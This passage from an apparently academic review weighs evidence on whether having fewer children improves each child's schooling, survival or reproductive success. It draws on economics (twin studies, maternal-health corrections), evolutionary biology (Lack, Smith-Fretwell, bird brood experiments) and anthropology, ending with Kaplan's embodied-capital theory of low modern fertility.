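However, the methods based on twins and sex mix measure only the effect on children born before the extra one, so they cannot settle the whole question. A family may protect its older children and still have less to give the youngest, as the IZA World of Labor review notes. Angrist and colleagues acknowledge this limit but think a large effect on younger children is unlikely, because they found similar results for older siblings in families of very different sizes.

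### Planned and unplanned births

An unexpected child may strain a family's finances more than a planned one, because parents who know that they want another can save for it. The same Norwegian team found evidence of this in *Small Family, Smart Family* (Black, Devereux and Salvanes, 2010), which used IQ scores as the measure of quality for men born from 1967 onwards. The birth of twins lowered their older brothers' scores, but an additional child that parents chose to have because of the sex of their first children did not. The IZA World of Labor review reports the same pattern for these men's schooling.

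The adaptive hypothesis is about parents who deliberately limit their families, so the effect of a planned child is more relevant than that of an unexpected twin. A couple deciding whether to have a third child can adjust their work, housing and savings to the decision, whereas parents of twins have a few months' warning at most. On this evidence, Norwegian parents who chose to stop at two children instead of three did not give their children higher IQs. But this conclusion assumes that the sex mix of siblings has no effect of its own, which the same authors had doubted in their earlier paper.

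### Whether healthy mothers hide the cost

The most serious criticism of the twin method is that twin births are not random. *The Twin Instrument* (Bhalotra and Clarke, 2018) draws on the same researchers' earlier analysis of 17 million births in 72 countries, in which healthier mothers were more likely to have twins. This held for sixteen measures of health, and among women who had not used IVF. The likely reason is that carrying twins is demanding, so less healthy women miscarry them more often.

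Healthier mothers also tend to have healthier and better-educated children. The older siblings of twins may therefore do well because of their mothers' health, and this can hide a loss caused by the extra child. Suppose that having a mother healthy enough to bear twins raises a child's schooling by $\gamma$, that a twin birth adds $\pi$ children to the family, and that the true effect of one more child is $\delta$. Older siblings of twins then differ from other children by $\delta\pi + \gamma$. Dividing by $\pi$ gives the twin estimate:

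$$\beta = \delta + \frac{\gamma}{\pi}$$

If $\delta$ is negative and $\gamma$ is positive, the estimate understates the cost of an extra child.

Bhalotra and Clarke tested this with data on more than a million births in 68 developing countries and about 225,000 in the United States. They compared children's schooling with that of others the same age, in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out results are. In developing countries, using the usual twin method, they estimated that the first two children in families with at least three births lost 2.8 percent of a standard deviation, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After they adjusted for the mother's health and education, the estimated loss was 4.6 percent and statistically significant.

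No survey can measure every aspect of a mother's health, so they also estimated $\gamma$. They used two events that changed women's health, the Biafran war in Nigeria and the arrival of the first antibiotics in the United States in the 1930s, and looked at how the affected women's children turned out. They put $\gamma$ at 0.4 to 0.6 percent of a standard deviation. From this estimate and its uncertainty, they calculated bounds that should contain the true effect of one more sibling. For children in developing countries from families with at least three births, one more sibling lowered children's outcomes by between slightly more than zero and about 6 percent of a standard deviation. For first-borns whose mothers had at least two births, the bounds included both positive and negative effects.

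Bhalotra and Clarke estimate the loss in developing countries at 0.15 to 0.19 years of schooling in their conclusion, though some of the midpoints they give elsewhere in the working paper imply only about 0.1. For the United States, their central estimate is 0.22 grades, but the range is from about zero to twice that.

The objection is sound, but the correction is small. With $\gamma$ at 0.6 percent of a standard deviation and $\pi$ at 0.75, the twin estimate is off by 0.8 percent of a standard deviation. That is about 0.03 years of schooling in the developing-country sample, where the standard deviation is 3.8 years. A correction of the same size would reduce the Norwegian estimate for first-borns from 0.038 years to about 0.01, which is still not negative. In Israel, the estimate based on the sex mix of siblings, which has little to do with the mother's health, was 0.054 years, close to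 the 0.031 from twins alone. If mothers' health were masking a large loss of schooling there, the two estimates should have differed more.

Another criticism, made by Mark Rosenzweig and Junsen Zhang in 2009, is that parents may put less money into twins, who are smaller at birth, and more into their older children, who would then seem to lose nothing from being in a larger family. Angrist and colleagues tested this on mothers who had their first child before 21. These women tended to have large families anyway, so twins barely changed the number of children they had. If parents were favouring older children over twins, first-borns with twin siblings should have done better than first-borns without them, but they did not.

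### Subsidized schooling and poorer countries

In Norway, education is free through college, so an additional child does not force parents to choose which of their children to educate. In many poorer countries, parents have to pay for textbooks, uniforms and lunches even where the school charges no fees, and fewer families can borrow. The IZA World of Labor review concludes that these differences are why researchers more often find a trade-off between child quantity and quality in developing countries.

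Vladimir Ponczek and André Portela Souza found in 2012 that Brazilian children with younger twin siblings had fallen behind in school. An extra child in the family also made boys aged 10 to 15 about 2 percentage points more likely to be working or looking for work, and girls 1.4 points. In Vietnam, which introduced a two-child limit in 1988, having more than two children reduced children's schooling.

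Researchers in China have found both benefits and harms from smaller families. Rosenzweig and Zhang compared twins with other children, taking birth weight into account, and concluded that an extra child slowed children's progress through school, made parents less likely to expect them to go to college and worsened their health. Researchers who compared children born just before and after the one-child policy took hold found that children without siblings got more schooling. But others, using regional differences in the rules, found that an extra sibling made children shorter for their age and had little effect on their education, with no significant effect for boys. Nancy Qian, cited by Angrist and colleagues, estimated that having a younger sibling increased older children's school enrolment.

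Results elsewhere are also mixed. An additional sibling had no significant effect on schooling for teenage girls in poor rural families in Mexico, or for children in sub-Saharan Africa. The review suggests that Mexico differs from Brazil because Mexican law required children to finish a given level of school, which most reach after 14, the age at which Brazilian children could leave.

Free schooling could plausibly explain the small effects in rich countries, but some evidence counts against it. Israel extended free education to two more grades in 1969 and to the last two grades of secondary school in 1978. If free schooling protected children in large families, those who grew up before these changes should have lost more from an extra sibling. Angrist and colleagues found no significant difference in this loss between the older and younger groups. Bhalotra and Clarke's estimate for the United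 States is also no smaller than the one for developing countries, though it is much less precise.

Angrist and colleagues suggest that parents may protect their children's education by working longer hours, taking cheaper holidays or drinking less. Some of what parents cut may also make little difference to the child. In the United States, Julio Cáceres-Delpiano found that an additional child made the oldest 1.2 percentage points less likely to attend private school, but no more likely to repeat a grade. The fall in private schooling is consistent with the economic model, which predicts that parents with more children buy less for each.

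### English families before modern contraception

In England before the late nineteenth century, the number of children a couple had depended much more on how easily they conceived than it does today, when parents can choose the size of their family fairly precisely. Marc Klemp and Jacob Weisdorf relied on this earlier link in *Fecundity, Fertility and the Formation of Human Capital* (2019), a study of English genealogies from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. They measured fecundity, the biological capacity to have children, by the time between a couple's wedding and their first birth.

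Couples who conceived quickly had more children. According to the IZA World of Labor review, the children of less fecund parents were more likely to be literate and to work in skilled, well-paid jobs. The method assumes that fecundity affected children only through the number of their siblings. If fecund parents were also healthier and had healthier children, the estimate understates how much a large family harmed children, for the same reason as with twins.

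Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins came to the opposite conclusion in *The Child Quality-Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1780-1880* (2016). They argued that family size in this period was largely luck, and found that it had little effect on children's education or lifespan. If they are right, the trade-off was weak even when most parents had to pay for schooling, which is when it should have been strongest. The English evidence therefore does not settle whether the trade-off was larger in the past.

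### What parents gain by having one child fewer

If a couple in Norway or Israel stops at two children instead of three, the best estimate is that the two get no extra schooling. In developing countries, they might each get 0.15 to 0.19 more years. That is close to the 0.20 to 0.35 years that students in one experiment gained when researchers told them how much secondary school would raise their earnings, so it could matter to a government deciding how to improve education. But even at the 14 percent return per year of schooling that Becker reported for Mexico, the extra schooling would raise each child's earnings by less than 3 percent, and the parents would have a third fewer children.

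These figures are for one child more or less, mostly in families that already had two or three, and the effect may differ at other sizes. In developing countries, Bhalotra and Clarke found that a second sibling helped first-borns but a third harmed them. The estimates from Norway and Israel also leave out inherited wealth. An heir who splits an estate equally with one sibling instead of two gets half rather than a third, which is 50 percent more. If small families give their children a large material advantage, it is more likely to come from property than from schooling.

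## The biological model of optimal offspring number

In rich countries, having an extra sibling seems to reduce a child's schooling little or not at all. Evolutionary biologists study instead whether having more offspring lowers each one's chances of surviving and reproducing. This work is part of life-history theory, which explains how organisms divide time and energy among growth, survival and reproduction. Much of the experimental evidence comes from birds.

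### Lack's hypothesis

In the 1940s the British ornithologist David Lack asked why birds lay as many eggs as they do and no more. He argued that selection acts mainly on individuals, so a bird that raises fewer young than its neighbours leaves fewer descendants, even if its restraint helps the species. Many biologists at the time thought that clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays in one breeding attempt, served the needs of the species. Some thought, for example, that birds in dangerous places laid large clutches to keep the population going.

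Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. In species whose parents feed their chicks, he thought the limit was how much food the parents could bring to the nest. Beyond a certain number of eggs, adding another leaves fewer surviving young, because more chicks die of hunger than the extra egg adds.

Biologists can test this idea by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If Lack was right, parents left with their own number of chicks should raise more survivors than parents who have gained or lost some. Some experiments, including one on great tits, have roughly supported this prediction. But Vander Werf (1992), in *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis*, combined 42 studies in which researchers had added chicks and found that enlarged broods produced, on average, more fledglings (young able to leave the nest) than normal ones. Godfray, Partridge and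 Harvey (1991), in *Clutch Size*, reviewed the field and concluded that most birds lay either the most productive number of eggs or slightly fewer. The few experiments on invertebrates suggested that they lay far fewer than the most productive number.

Part of the discrepancy arises because counting fledglings misses effects that appear later in life. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) describes experiments on collared flycatchers and kestrels in which chicks from enlarged broods were less likely to survive to breed. Those that did breed laid smaller clutches in their first season. In a laboratory study of a parasitic wasp, young from larger clutches survived almost as well as others but grew up smaller and less fertile.

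The experiments can also make large broods look less demanding than they are. A bird given an extra chick did not have to produce the egg. Godfray and colleagues also point out that researchers often use nest boxes, where predators and parasites may be less of a problem than in natural nests. These flaws weaken the case against Lack's hypothesis, but biologists have also had to change the hypothesis because it treats each clutch as if it were the parents' only one.

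### Dividing a fixed budget

Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell published the standard mathematical version of the trade-off in 1974. A parent has a fixed amount of resources $R$ and invests $s$ in each offspring, so it can have $R/s$ of them. Let $f(s)$ be the chance that an offspring survives to breed. The expected number of survivors is

$$F(s) = \frac{R}{s}\,f(s)$$

To find the best investment, differentiate with respect to $s$ and set the result to zero:

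$$F'(s) = R\left[\frac{f'(s)}{s} - \frac{f(s)}{s^2}\right] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f'(s) = \frac{f(s)}{s}$$

The right-hand side, $f(s)/s$, is the average chance of survival gained per unit invested in an offspring. The left-hand side, $f'(s)$, is the gain from the next unit. The parent should invest more in each offspring as long as the next unit adds more than the average, and does better to put it into another offspring once it adds less. Lack's approach usually gives the same answer, since choosing the number of offspring also fixes the share that each receives.

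Suppose that

$$f(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+100}$$

Then $f'(s) = 200s/(s^2+100)^2$ and $f(s)/s = s/(s^2+100)$. These are equal when $s^2 + 100 = 200$, so the best investment is 10 units per offspring. The table compares this with investing half or twice as much.

| Resources, $R$ | Offspring | Investment in each, $s$ | Chance of survival, $f(s)$ | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 20 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
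| 60 | 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 12 | 5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 120 | 6 | 20 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 120 | 12 | 10 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 120 | 24 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

A parent with 60 units does best with six offspring, even though half of them die. Each would be more likely to survive in a family of three, but fewer would survive in total. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder consider it a distinctive prediction of evolutionary theory that parents should readily sacrifice their own well-being, and that of any one child, if further births increase their fitness. Parents in an economic model, who may care about how well each child lives, could easily prefer the family of three.

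The result depends on the shape of $f$. In the example, the first few units given to an offspring achieve almost nothing, as they would for a human baby fed for only a week. If $f(s)$ were $s/(s+10)$ instead, each unit would add less than the one before it, and the parent would do best to spread its resources over as many offspring as possible. The model also assumes that better-provisioned offspring do better. Biologists have tested this directly in lizards by removing yolk from some eggs. The hatchlings were healthy but small, and they ran more slowly, which probably made them easier to catch.

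### What a richer parent should do

The rule $f'(s) = f(s)/s$ does not include the parent's resources, $R$, so the best investment in each offspring does not depend on them. When $R$ doubles from 60 to 120, the best investment stays at 10 and the best number of offspring doubles from 6 to 12. In the basic model, a richer parent should therefore have more offspring and spend no more on each. The economic example in which only income doubled gave the same result.

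A more elaborate model gives a similar result. In *Differential allocation of parental investment and the trade-off between size and number*, Ratikainen, Haaland and Wright (2018) simulated females who raise a series of clutches with partners of varying quality. When partner quality affected only the cost of reproduction, females adjusted the number of offspring but not the investment in each. They changed the investment only if partner quality affected how much the offspring gained from it.

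To explain small rich families as adaptive, a biologist therefore has to assume that investment pays off differently for rich parents. Kaplan's theory of embodied capital, meaning the strength, health, skill and knowledge that investment builds up in a body, offers one reason why it might. In the example, this means replacing the 100 in $f(s)$ with a larger number. Let

$$f(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+k^2}$$

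The best investment per offspring is then $k$. If $k$ is 40, a parent with 120 units to invest should have three offspring, of whom 1.5 will succeed on average. If the parent had six, an average of 1.2 would succeed.

This parent is right to stop at three, but still has half as many successful offspring as the parent who had 60 units and a $k$ of 10. A small rich family can thus be adaptive for the parents who choose it and still leave fewer descendants than a large poor one. But this result requires a child of the rich parent who receives 40 units to be two and a half times as likely to succeed as one who receives 20, which is a demanding assumption in countries where nearly all children already survive.

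### Present and future broods

The Smith-Fretwell parent spends all its resources on one set of offspring. Most birds breed in several seasons, and a parent that exhausts itself feeding one brood may not live to raise another. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, set out the usual model. If $C(E)$ is the number of surviving offspring a parent gets from this brood by making effort $E$, and $V(E)$ is the number it can expect from later broods, it should choose the effort that maximizes $C + V$, which requires

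$$C'(E) + V'(E) = 0$$

At that point, a little more effort would gain as many offspring now as it would cost later.

Suppose the parent with six chicks and 3 expected survivors has a 50 percent chance of living to breed once more, when it would again expect 3. Its expected total is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. If it raised only five chicks, with the same effort per chick, it would expect 2.5 survivors. If the lighter workload increased its own chance of survival to 75 percent, its total would be 2.5 + 2.25 = 4.75. The smaller brood would then produce more survivors over the parent's lifetime, although a researcher who counted only the first season would find fewer. Kestrels fit this pattern, since those given extra chicks raised more young but were less likely to survive themselves.

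Parents can also increase $R$ by working harder. McKinnon and colleagues combined 62 studies of 31 bird species and found that parents brought food more often when researchers added chicks and less often when they removed them. For a given proportional change in brood size, parents responded about twice as strongly to removed chicks as to added ones. The theory also predicts that birds that can expect more future broods should respond less to extra chicks, but the evidence for this was weak. A species' typical adult survival rate and clutch size explained little of the variation in parents' responses.

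Raising more chicks also seems to reduce parents' survival too little to explain why birds lay so few eggs. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, estimated that each extra chick lowered a parent's odds of surviving the year by about 5 percent. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though the effect was clearer when they measured it relative to the species' usual clutch size. Using the estimate, they projected that most birds would gain from raising larger broods throughout their lives.

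One reviewer objected that this calculation leaves out the harm to the chicks, which may bear most of the burden of a larger brood. Winder and colleagues replied in their published *Author Response* that the original hypothesis about parental survival might be wrong or overrated. Even if a larger brood does little harm to the parents, the experiments on flycatchers and kestrels suggest that it harms their chicks more, so the projection probably overstates the benefit.

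### A lifetime of single births

Women usually have one child at a time, over twenty years or more. Lack's model and Becker's both treat all of a family's children as if they were born at once. The economist Ronald Lee has criticized Becker's model for this. According to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, this simplification has led researchers to exaggerate how much the trade-off between the number and quality of children affects human families.

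Parents who have children one after another can respond to events. They can wait longer before the next birth after a bad harvest, or have another baby if one dies. Their children also need different things at different ages. By the time a seventh child is born in a farming village, the eldest may be growing food and minding the younger ones. Grandparents and other relatives often help too. Some family benefits, such as reputation, do not shrink when more children share them, and siblings can be allies later in life.

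A woman may also have few children for reasons unrelated to how well those children will do. Undernourishment, hard physical work and breastfeeding make conception less likely, which probably protects mothers from pregnancies that would endanger their own lives and those of the children they already have. A woman may delay marriage to find a better husband, or have fewer children because she spends years between partners. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think that these factors explain more of the variation in fertility before the demographic transition than trade-offs between the number and quality of children do.

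### Births and survival without modern contraception

Nicholas Blurton Jones carried out one of the first human tests in 1986, among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari in southern Africa. He found that children born soon after an older sibling were much more likely to die. A likely reason is that mothers usually stop breastfeeding one child when they become pregnant with the next. !Kung women who left long gaps between births might have raised at least as many children as women who gave birth more often.

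However, researchers who later compared !Kung women by their total number of births did not find that mothers of many children lost a larger share of them. The Ache, another foraging people, showed no such pattern either. Among the !Kung, people with more siblings even had more children. Patricia Draper and Raymond Hames suggested that the siblings helped by sharing food, looking after children and giving them access to more land for foraging. A short gap between births can evidently harm a baby without leaving large families worse off overall.

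In farming populations, women with more births tend to lose a larger proportion of their children, but this alone does not make a smaller family fitter. If four births produce three survivors and eight produce five, the survival rate falls from 75 to 63 percent, but the mother of eight still has two more surviving children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found only one study in which the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births. This was Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie's 2002 study of the Dogon, a farming people in Mali. In the other studies, each further birth might add less than the one before, but it still increased the number of surviving children.

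They concluded that high fertility often increases child deaths, but seldom by so much that a woman would have had more surviving children by giving birth less often. One explanation is that parents in such places cannot prevent many of the deaths. Once a child has food and basic care, its survival may depend mostly on disease, drought or war, and extra attention makes little difference. In support of this, an analysis of African household surveys found that the number of births in a family predicted child deaths more strongly where fewer children died.

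Borgerhoff Mulder counted grandchildren, not just surviving children, among the Kipsigis, who farm and keep livestock in Kenya. Women who had more than six or seven children survive to age five gained fewer grandchildren from each additional child, especially if they were poor.

Gillespie and colleagues used Finnish church registers to follow 437 women born between 1709 and 1815, together with their children and grandchildren. They compared landowning families with those that rented land or had none. The averages per woman were as follows.

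| | Landless | Landowning |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 5.90 | 7.53 |
| Children who survived to breed | 2.66 | 3.56 |
| Grandchildren | 12.25 | 18.15 |

The landowners had 28 percent more births than the landless, and about the same proportion of their children survived to breed (47 percent, compared with 45 percent). This is close to the basic model's prediction that richer parents have more offspring with the same chance of survival. But the landowners' children had slightly larger families, so wealth seems to have improved their biological quality somewhat as well.

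Among both landowners and the landless, the share of children who survived to breed fell by about 3 percentage points with each additional birth. For landowners, this did not change the number of grandchildren per birth, because the surviving children of more fertile women had more children. For the landless, each additional birth lowered the average number of grandchildren per birth by 0.12. Gillespie and colleagues take this as evidence that poor families faced a trade-off.

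But the loss was not large enough to make small families fitter. At the overall average of 6.61 births, a landless woman could expect about 1.93 grandchildren per birth. If that figure fell by 0.12 with each further birth, her total number of grandchildren would have kept rising until about eleven births, almost twice the average for landless women. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a landless couple who stopped at two or three births would have had far fewer grandchildren than their neighbours.

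### Hidden differences between parents

Like simple comparisons of family size and schooling, all these human studies compare different families. Differences between parents may hide the drawbacks of an extra child, because richer or healthier parents can raise more children and also invest more in each.

In the Smith-Fretwell example, differences in wealth can completely hide the trade-off between the number of offspring and their survival. Suppose half the parents in a village have 60 units of resources and half have 120, and all of them choose the best number of offspring. The poorer parents have six children, the richer ones have twelve, and half the children survive in both groups. If a poor family had twelve, its children's survival rate would fall from 50 to 20 percent. But a researcher who did not know how rich the parents were would conclude that an extra child does not reduce its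 siblings' chances of survival.

Birds provide good evidence that such masking occurs. When researchers added chicks to a nest, the parents' survival tended to fall. But in unaltered broods, Winder and colleagues found that parents with larger clutches were more likely to survive. The two opposing effects were similar in size, and the difference between them was highly significant. Birds in good condition apparently lay more eggs and are still more likely to survive.

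Researchers can correct for wealth only as far as they can measure it. Landless Finns included both tenant farmers and people with no access to land, so some unmeasured differences must remain within the group. Unmeasured differences could also explain why the children of the most fertile landowners had large families. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that these children might have inherited their mothers' fertility or learned to want large families, as well as benefiting from greater resources.

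The opposite error occurs when child deaths lead to more births. A mother whose baby dies stops breastfeeding and can conceive again sooner, and parents may have extra children to replace those they have lost or expect to lose. Suppose two couples each want four surviving children. One loses none and stops at four births, while the other loses three and has seven. The survival rate is 100 percent in the first family and 57 percent in the second, even though the number of births had no effect on survival. Some researchers leave out very short gaps between births, which often follow a death, but any cut-off is arbitrary.

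It is hard to tell which error is larger. The first weakens the conclusion that extra births usually increase the number of surviving children, because unusually healthy or well-off women may account for most of the large families with many survivors. If deaths cause births, however, some of the extra births in the data merely replaced children who had died. Births would then seem to add fewer survivors than they really do, and the case for large families would be stronger than it looks.

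Twin births offer a partial check on how an extra child affects fitness, as they do for schooling. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Virpi Lummaa and others, who found that having twins increased a woman's fitness only where resources were abundant and fairly constant. This suggests that poorer families were nearer their limit than comparisons of total births imply. As in the schooling studies, the better health of twins' mothers may hide some of the harm from an extra child.

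In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, Lynch (2016) used two centuries of Icelandic genealogical records and reported that each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average. But this reduces the parents' fitness only if they lose more descendants through the shorter lives than they gain through the additional child.

### Land, livestock and heirs

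Siblings compete most clearly where parents have property to pass on. Ruth Mace and Borgerhoff Mulder found that in East African herding societies, where a man's marriage prospects depend heavily on his family's wealth, men with more brothers had fewer children. Women did not inherit, and those with more sisters had either about as many children as other women or more.

Mhairi Gibson and Eshetu Gurmu used a land reform in rural Ethiopia to test whether inheritance explained the disadvantage of having many siblings. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where land was inherited from parents, but the number of siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed the land. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of large and small families, because it links the disadvantage to the resource the brothers had to share.

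In theory, this cost could be high enough for parents to do best with fewer children, and some mathematical models of herders and farmers give that result. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that parents have usually solved the problem by treating their children unequally. Many societies gave all or most of the land to one son, often the eldest, as Finnish families usually did. Parents could not know which children would survive or be able to run a farm, so it made sense to have several and favour one, which researchers call an "heirs and spares" strategy.

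Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that having few births in order to advance one's children became common only with the demographic transition and does not simply continue older behaviour. If so, past selection may have favoured spacing births and concentrating property on an heir without favouring a general preference for two children. This is a problem for both the adaptive and mismatch hypotheses, because anyone who traces modern small families to evolved psychology has to explain how mechanisms that rarely kept our ancestors' families small could do so now.

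## Embodied capital and the evolved tendency to invest in few children

Hillard Kaplan has tried to explain how a psychology that seldom kept our ancestors' families small could do so today. In his theory, people evolved to build up skill in themselves and their children for as long as it was worthwhile, and their bodies turned the food that skill brought in into births. Modern economies also reward skill heavily, but with money, which has no such direct effect on births. He is therefore not claiming that people evolved to want few children.

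### A living that takes decades to learn

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, start with diet. Human ancestors lived by hunting and gathering for more than two million years and began farming about 10,000 years ago. Chimpanzees rely heavily on foods that are easy to collect, while hunter-gatherers live almost entirely on foods they have to hunt or extract, for instance by digging. These hunted and extracted foods are rich in nutrients and come in large packages, but getting them takes strength, coordination and years of practice.

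From about the age of six, chimpanzees find as much food as they eat. Hunter-gatherers do not manage this until late adolescence or early adulthood, and both men and women reach their peak production of the most difficult foods only in their mid-thirties. By that age they produce far more than they eat, and the surplus feeds the young. Grandparents contribute as well as parents, so food flows from old to young across three generations.

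Such a long apprenticeship is worthwhile only for someone who lives long enough to use it. Suppose a young forager can either gather fruit or spend ten years learning to hunt. While learning, he brings in 1,000 calories a day less than he would by gathering, and afterwards he brings in 500 more. He needs twenty years of hunting to make up the loss, so he should learn to hunt if he can expect to hunt for thirty-five years, but not if he can expect only fifteen.

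Once people have valuable skills, each further year of life produces more food, so selection in turn favours bodies that invest more in staying alive. Kaplan and Lancaster include the large brain in this process because it uses present experience to improve later performance, so its benefits make up for the resources it uses only slowly. Sharing food also helped people survive illness and injury, and tools helped them fend off predators. In Kaplan's theory, the difficult diet, long childhood, large brain and long life evolved together.

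Researchers disagree about how much of the long childhood is needed for learning. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe found in 2001 that among children of the Hadza, an East African foraging people, climbing, digging and archery improved with physical growth and not with practice. Kaplan and colleagues respond that in every foraging society with data, people know that hunting takes many years to learn and feed young men while they learn it. That is weaker evidence than a comparison of practised and unpractised hunters of the same size. The disagreement matters for modern fertility because Kaplan's theory requires parents to respond to how much children gain from learning, not just to feed them until they are fully grown.

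There is better evidence that foragers adjust what they ask of their children. Ache and Hadza children produce much more food when fruit is in season. Blurton Jones and others found that !Kung parents consciously weigh the dangers of sending children out to forage. They also found that Hadza and !Kung children differ in how much food they produce because food is easier to reach and the land is less dangerous in some places than in others.

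### Investing in survival and in adult income

In 1996 Kaplan published a model that divides parents' investment in a child into a part that improves the child's chance of surviving and a part that increases its income as an adult, which for a forager means the food it can produce. As in the Smith-Fretwell model, parents divide a fixed income among their children, so they have fewer children when either kind of investment becomes more rewarding.

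The two kinds of investment also reinforce each other, through the interaction that Becker and Lewis described in terms of shadow prices. Kaplan and colleagues therefore expect fertility to change greatly when the returns to investing in survival and in income rise together.

Falling child mortality affects fertility in a less obvious way. Let $I$ be the parents' income, $a$ the cost of a child in its first, most dangerous years, $s$ its chance of surviving them, and $b$ the cost of raising a survivor to adulthood. In a simplified version of the model, the numbers of births and of surviving children are

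$$n = \frac{I}{a+sb}, \qquad sn = \frac{I}{a/s+b}$$

The table sets $I$ at 120 and $a$ at 10.

| Case | $s$ | $b$ | Expected cost of a birth | Births | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High child mortality | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Child mortality falls | 0.9 | 20 | 28 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Parents also pay for schooling | 0.9 | 50 | 55 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

When more children survive, parents have to feed more of them for longer, so they can support fewer births. But as long as $b$ stays the same, the number of survivors rises. Lower mortality alone therefore cannot explain the fall in surviving children per woman in the United States. Parents must also have started investing more in each child. In Kaplan's model, they would do this for two reasons. Each birth takes more resources than before, which favours investing more in each child, and schooling may raise adult income more than it used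 to.

### How food regulated births

Kaplan and colleagues propose that foragers' psychology governed how hard they worked, how long they breastfed a baby and how long they kept feeding older children, and that women's bodies then adjusted the number of births. Foragers did not need to plan family size for this system to work.

Breastfeeding, hunger and hard physical work all make conception less likely, so a mother who nursed a sickly baby for longer also waited longer for the next one. Where children could find much of their own food, the adults had more to eat and could support more births, but births had to be further apart where children needed years of feeding while they learned to hunt.

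Under these conditions, families that produced more food could raise more descendants. People who tried to produce as much as possible over their lifetimes, and helped their children do the same, would have come close to maximizing their fitness without thinking about how many children to have.

This part of the theory has some support. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that researchers who measure wealth as food energy have often found that greater wealth goes with much higher reproductive success. But many studies have found no relationship between wealth and fertility, or a negative one, especially in small-scale societies that have become involved in markets.

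### What money and schooling changed

Nearly all the wealth of hunter-gatherers is energy stored in their bodies. Kaplan and colleagues call wealth held outside the body, such as land, cattle and money, extra-somatic wealth. Once a woman is well fed, more money does not make her ovulate more regularly. It leads to more children only if she decides to spend it on them, and Kaplan and colleagues see no mechanism to ensure that she does. People whose psychology responds to future wealth may instead keep accumulating it at the expense of having children. Almost everyone in a rich country eats enough to conceive easily, so people who want small families have to prevent births.

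Wealth outside the body cannot by itself explain low fertility. Farmers and herders have owned land and livestock for thousands of years, and in eighteenth-century Finland landowning women had more births than landless women. Kaplan's theory therefore also depends on a more recent change, the rising return to skill.

He attributes that rise to longer adult lives, as Becker also did, and to new methods of production that increased the demand for skilled workers. The demographer Samuel Preston thought that the effect of longer lives was comparatively small, as it was in Becker's figures for Mexico. The evidence for the effect of new production methods is stronger. In 1958, American men with graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only elementary schooling. By 1990 they earned more than 3.5 times as much.

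Parents' efforts could also make more difference once fewer children died of causes their parents couldn't control. *Optimizing Modern Family Size* (Lawson and Mace, 2010) cites Sonalde Desai's comparison of 15 developing populations, in which having many siblings stunted children's growth more where people had better access to safe water and health care. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder likewise report that in developing countries the best evidence of competition between siblings comes from richer and more urban areas.

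Kaplan and colleagues use differences in these returns to explain why the rich reduced their fertility first. Wealthy parents in the nineteenth century lost fewer children and were better educated, so they could educate their children more efficiently and gained more by doing so. Public health and state schools later extended the same incentives to poorer families. Kaplan and colleagues expected fertility to end up about equal across income groups, because the higher incomes of the rich would offset their higher spending on each child. This prediction was reasonably good, since fertility now varies little with income in many rich countries.

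### Why some people have fewer than two

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these incentives led most parents to want two children, and that educated people often have fewer because they start late. They tested this with a national survey of 13,007 Americans and interviews with more than 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico.

Education delayed parenthood much more for women born later. Among women born between 1920 and 1941, those with a bachelor's degree married 2.9 years later than those who stopped after high school, and then waited 0.7 years longer to have a child. For women born from 1942 onwards, the gaps were 3.7 and 2 years. Those aged 35 to 44 had the following numbers of children.

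| Women's education | Average number of children | Share with none or one |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 2.77 | 21% |
| High school | 2.22 | 24% |
| Bachelor's degree | 1.95 | 36% |
| Graduate degree | 1.43 | 50% |

Some of the more educated women may have had another child later, so the final differences were probably a little smaller. Among women over 40, 5 percent of those who had married or moved in with a partner before 25 were childless, compared with 88 percent of those who first did so after 40. Couples had also become more likely to stop at two. In Albuquerque, the odds that a couple with two children had a third in any given year were about 70 percent lower after 1962 than during the baby boom.

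Kaplan and colleagues think divorce adds to the delay. People who plan to invest heavily in children lose more if the marriage fails, so they may take longer to choose a partner and then wait before having a child. Among children of the least educated men, the share who stopped living with their father before age six rose from about 5 percent for those born before 1960 to 23 percent for those born in the 1980s. Among children of men with graduate degrees, it stayed between 5 and 8 percent. This fits the idea that educated men chose more carefully, but money or other differences could also have kept their marriages together. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of greater caution and that they ran some of the analyses before forming their hypotheses.

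The Albuquerque interviews also show that each additional full sibling lowered the odds that a father helped pay for a child's college education by about 19 percent, and the amount he gave by about 10 percent. Yet the number of full siblings had no significant relationship with whether the child went to college. The extra spending per child in small families did not visibly increase the child's chance of attending, much as in the Norwegian and Israeli studies of schooling.

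### A mismatch hypothesis

Kaplan and colleagues state that modern responses to schooling and wages "do not maximize fitness". They see no reason to expect people to respond adaptively to competitive labour markets and a vast choice of consumer goods, which have existed for only about 150 years. They also cite their earlier study of Albuquerque men as evidence that modern fertility is below the level that would maximize fitness. Their theory is therefore a mismatch hypothesis, although they write about investment and returns, as do those who think that low fertility is adaptive.

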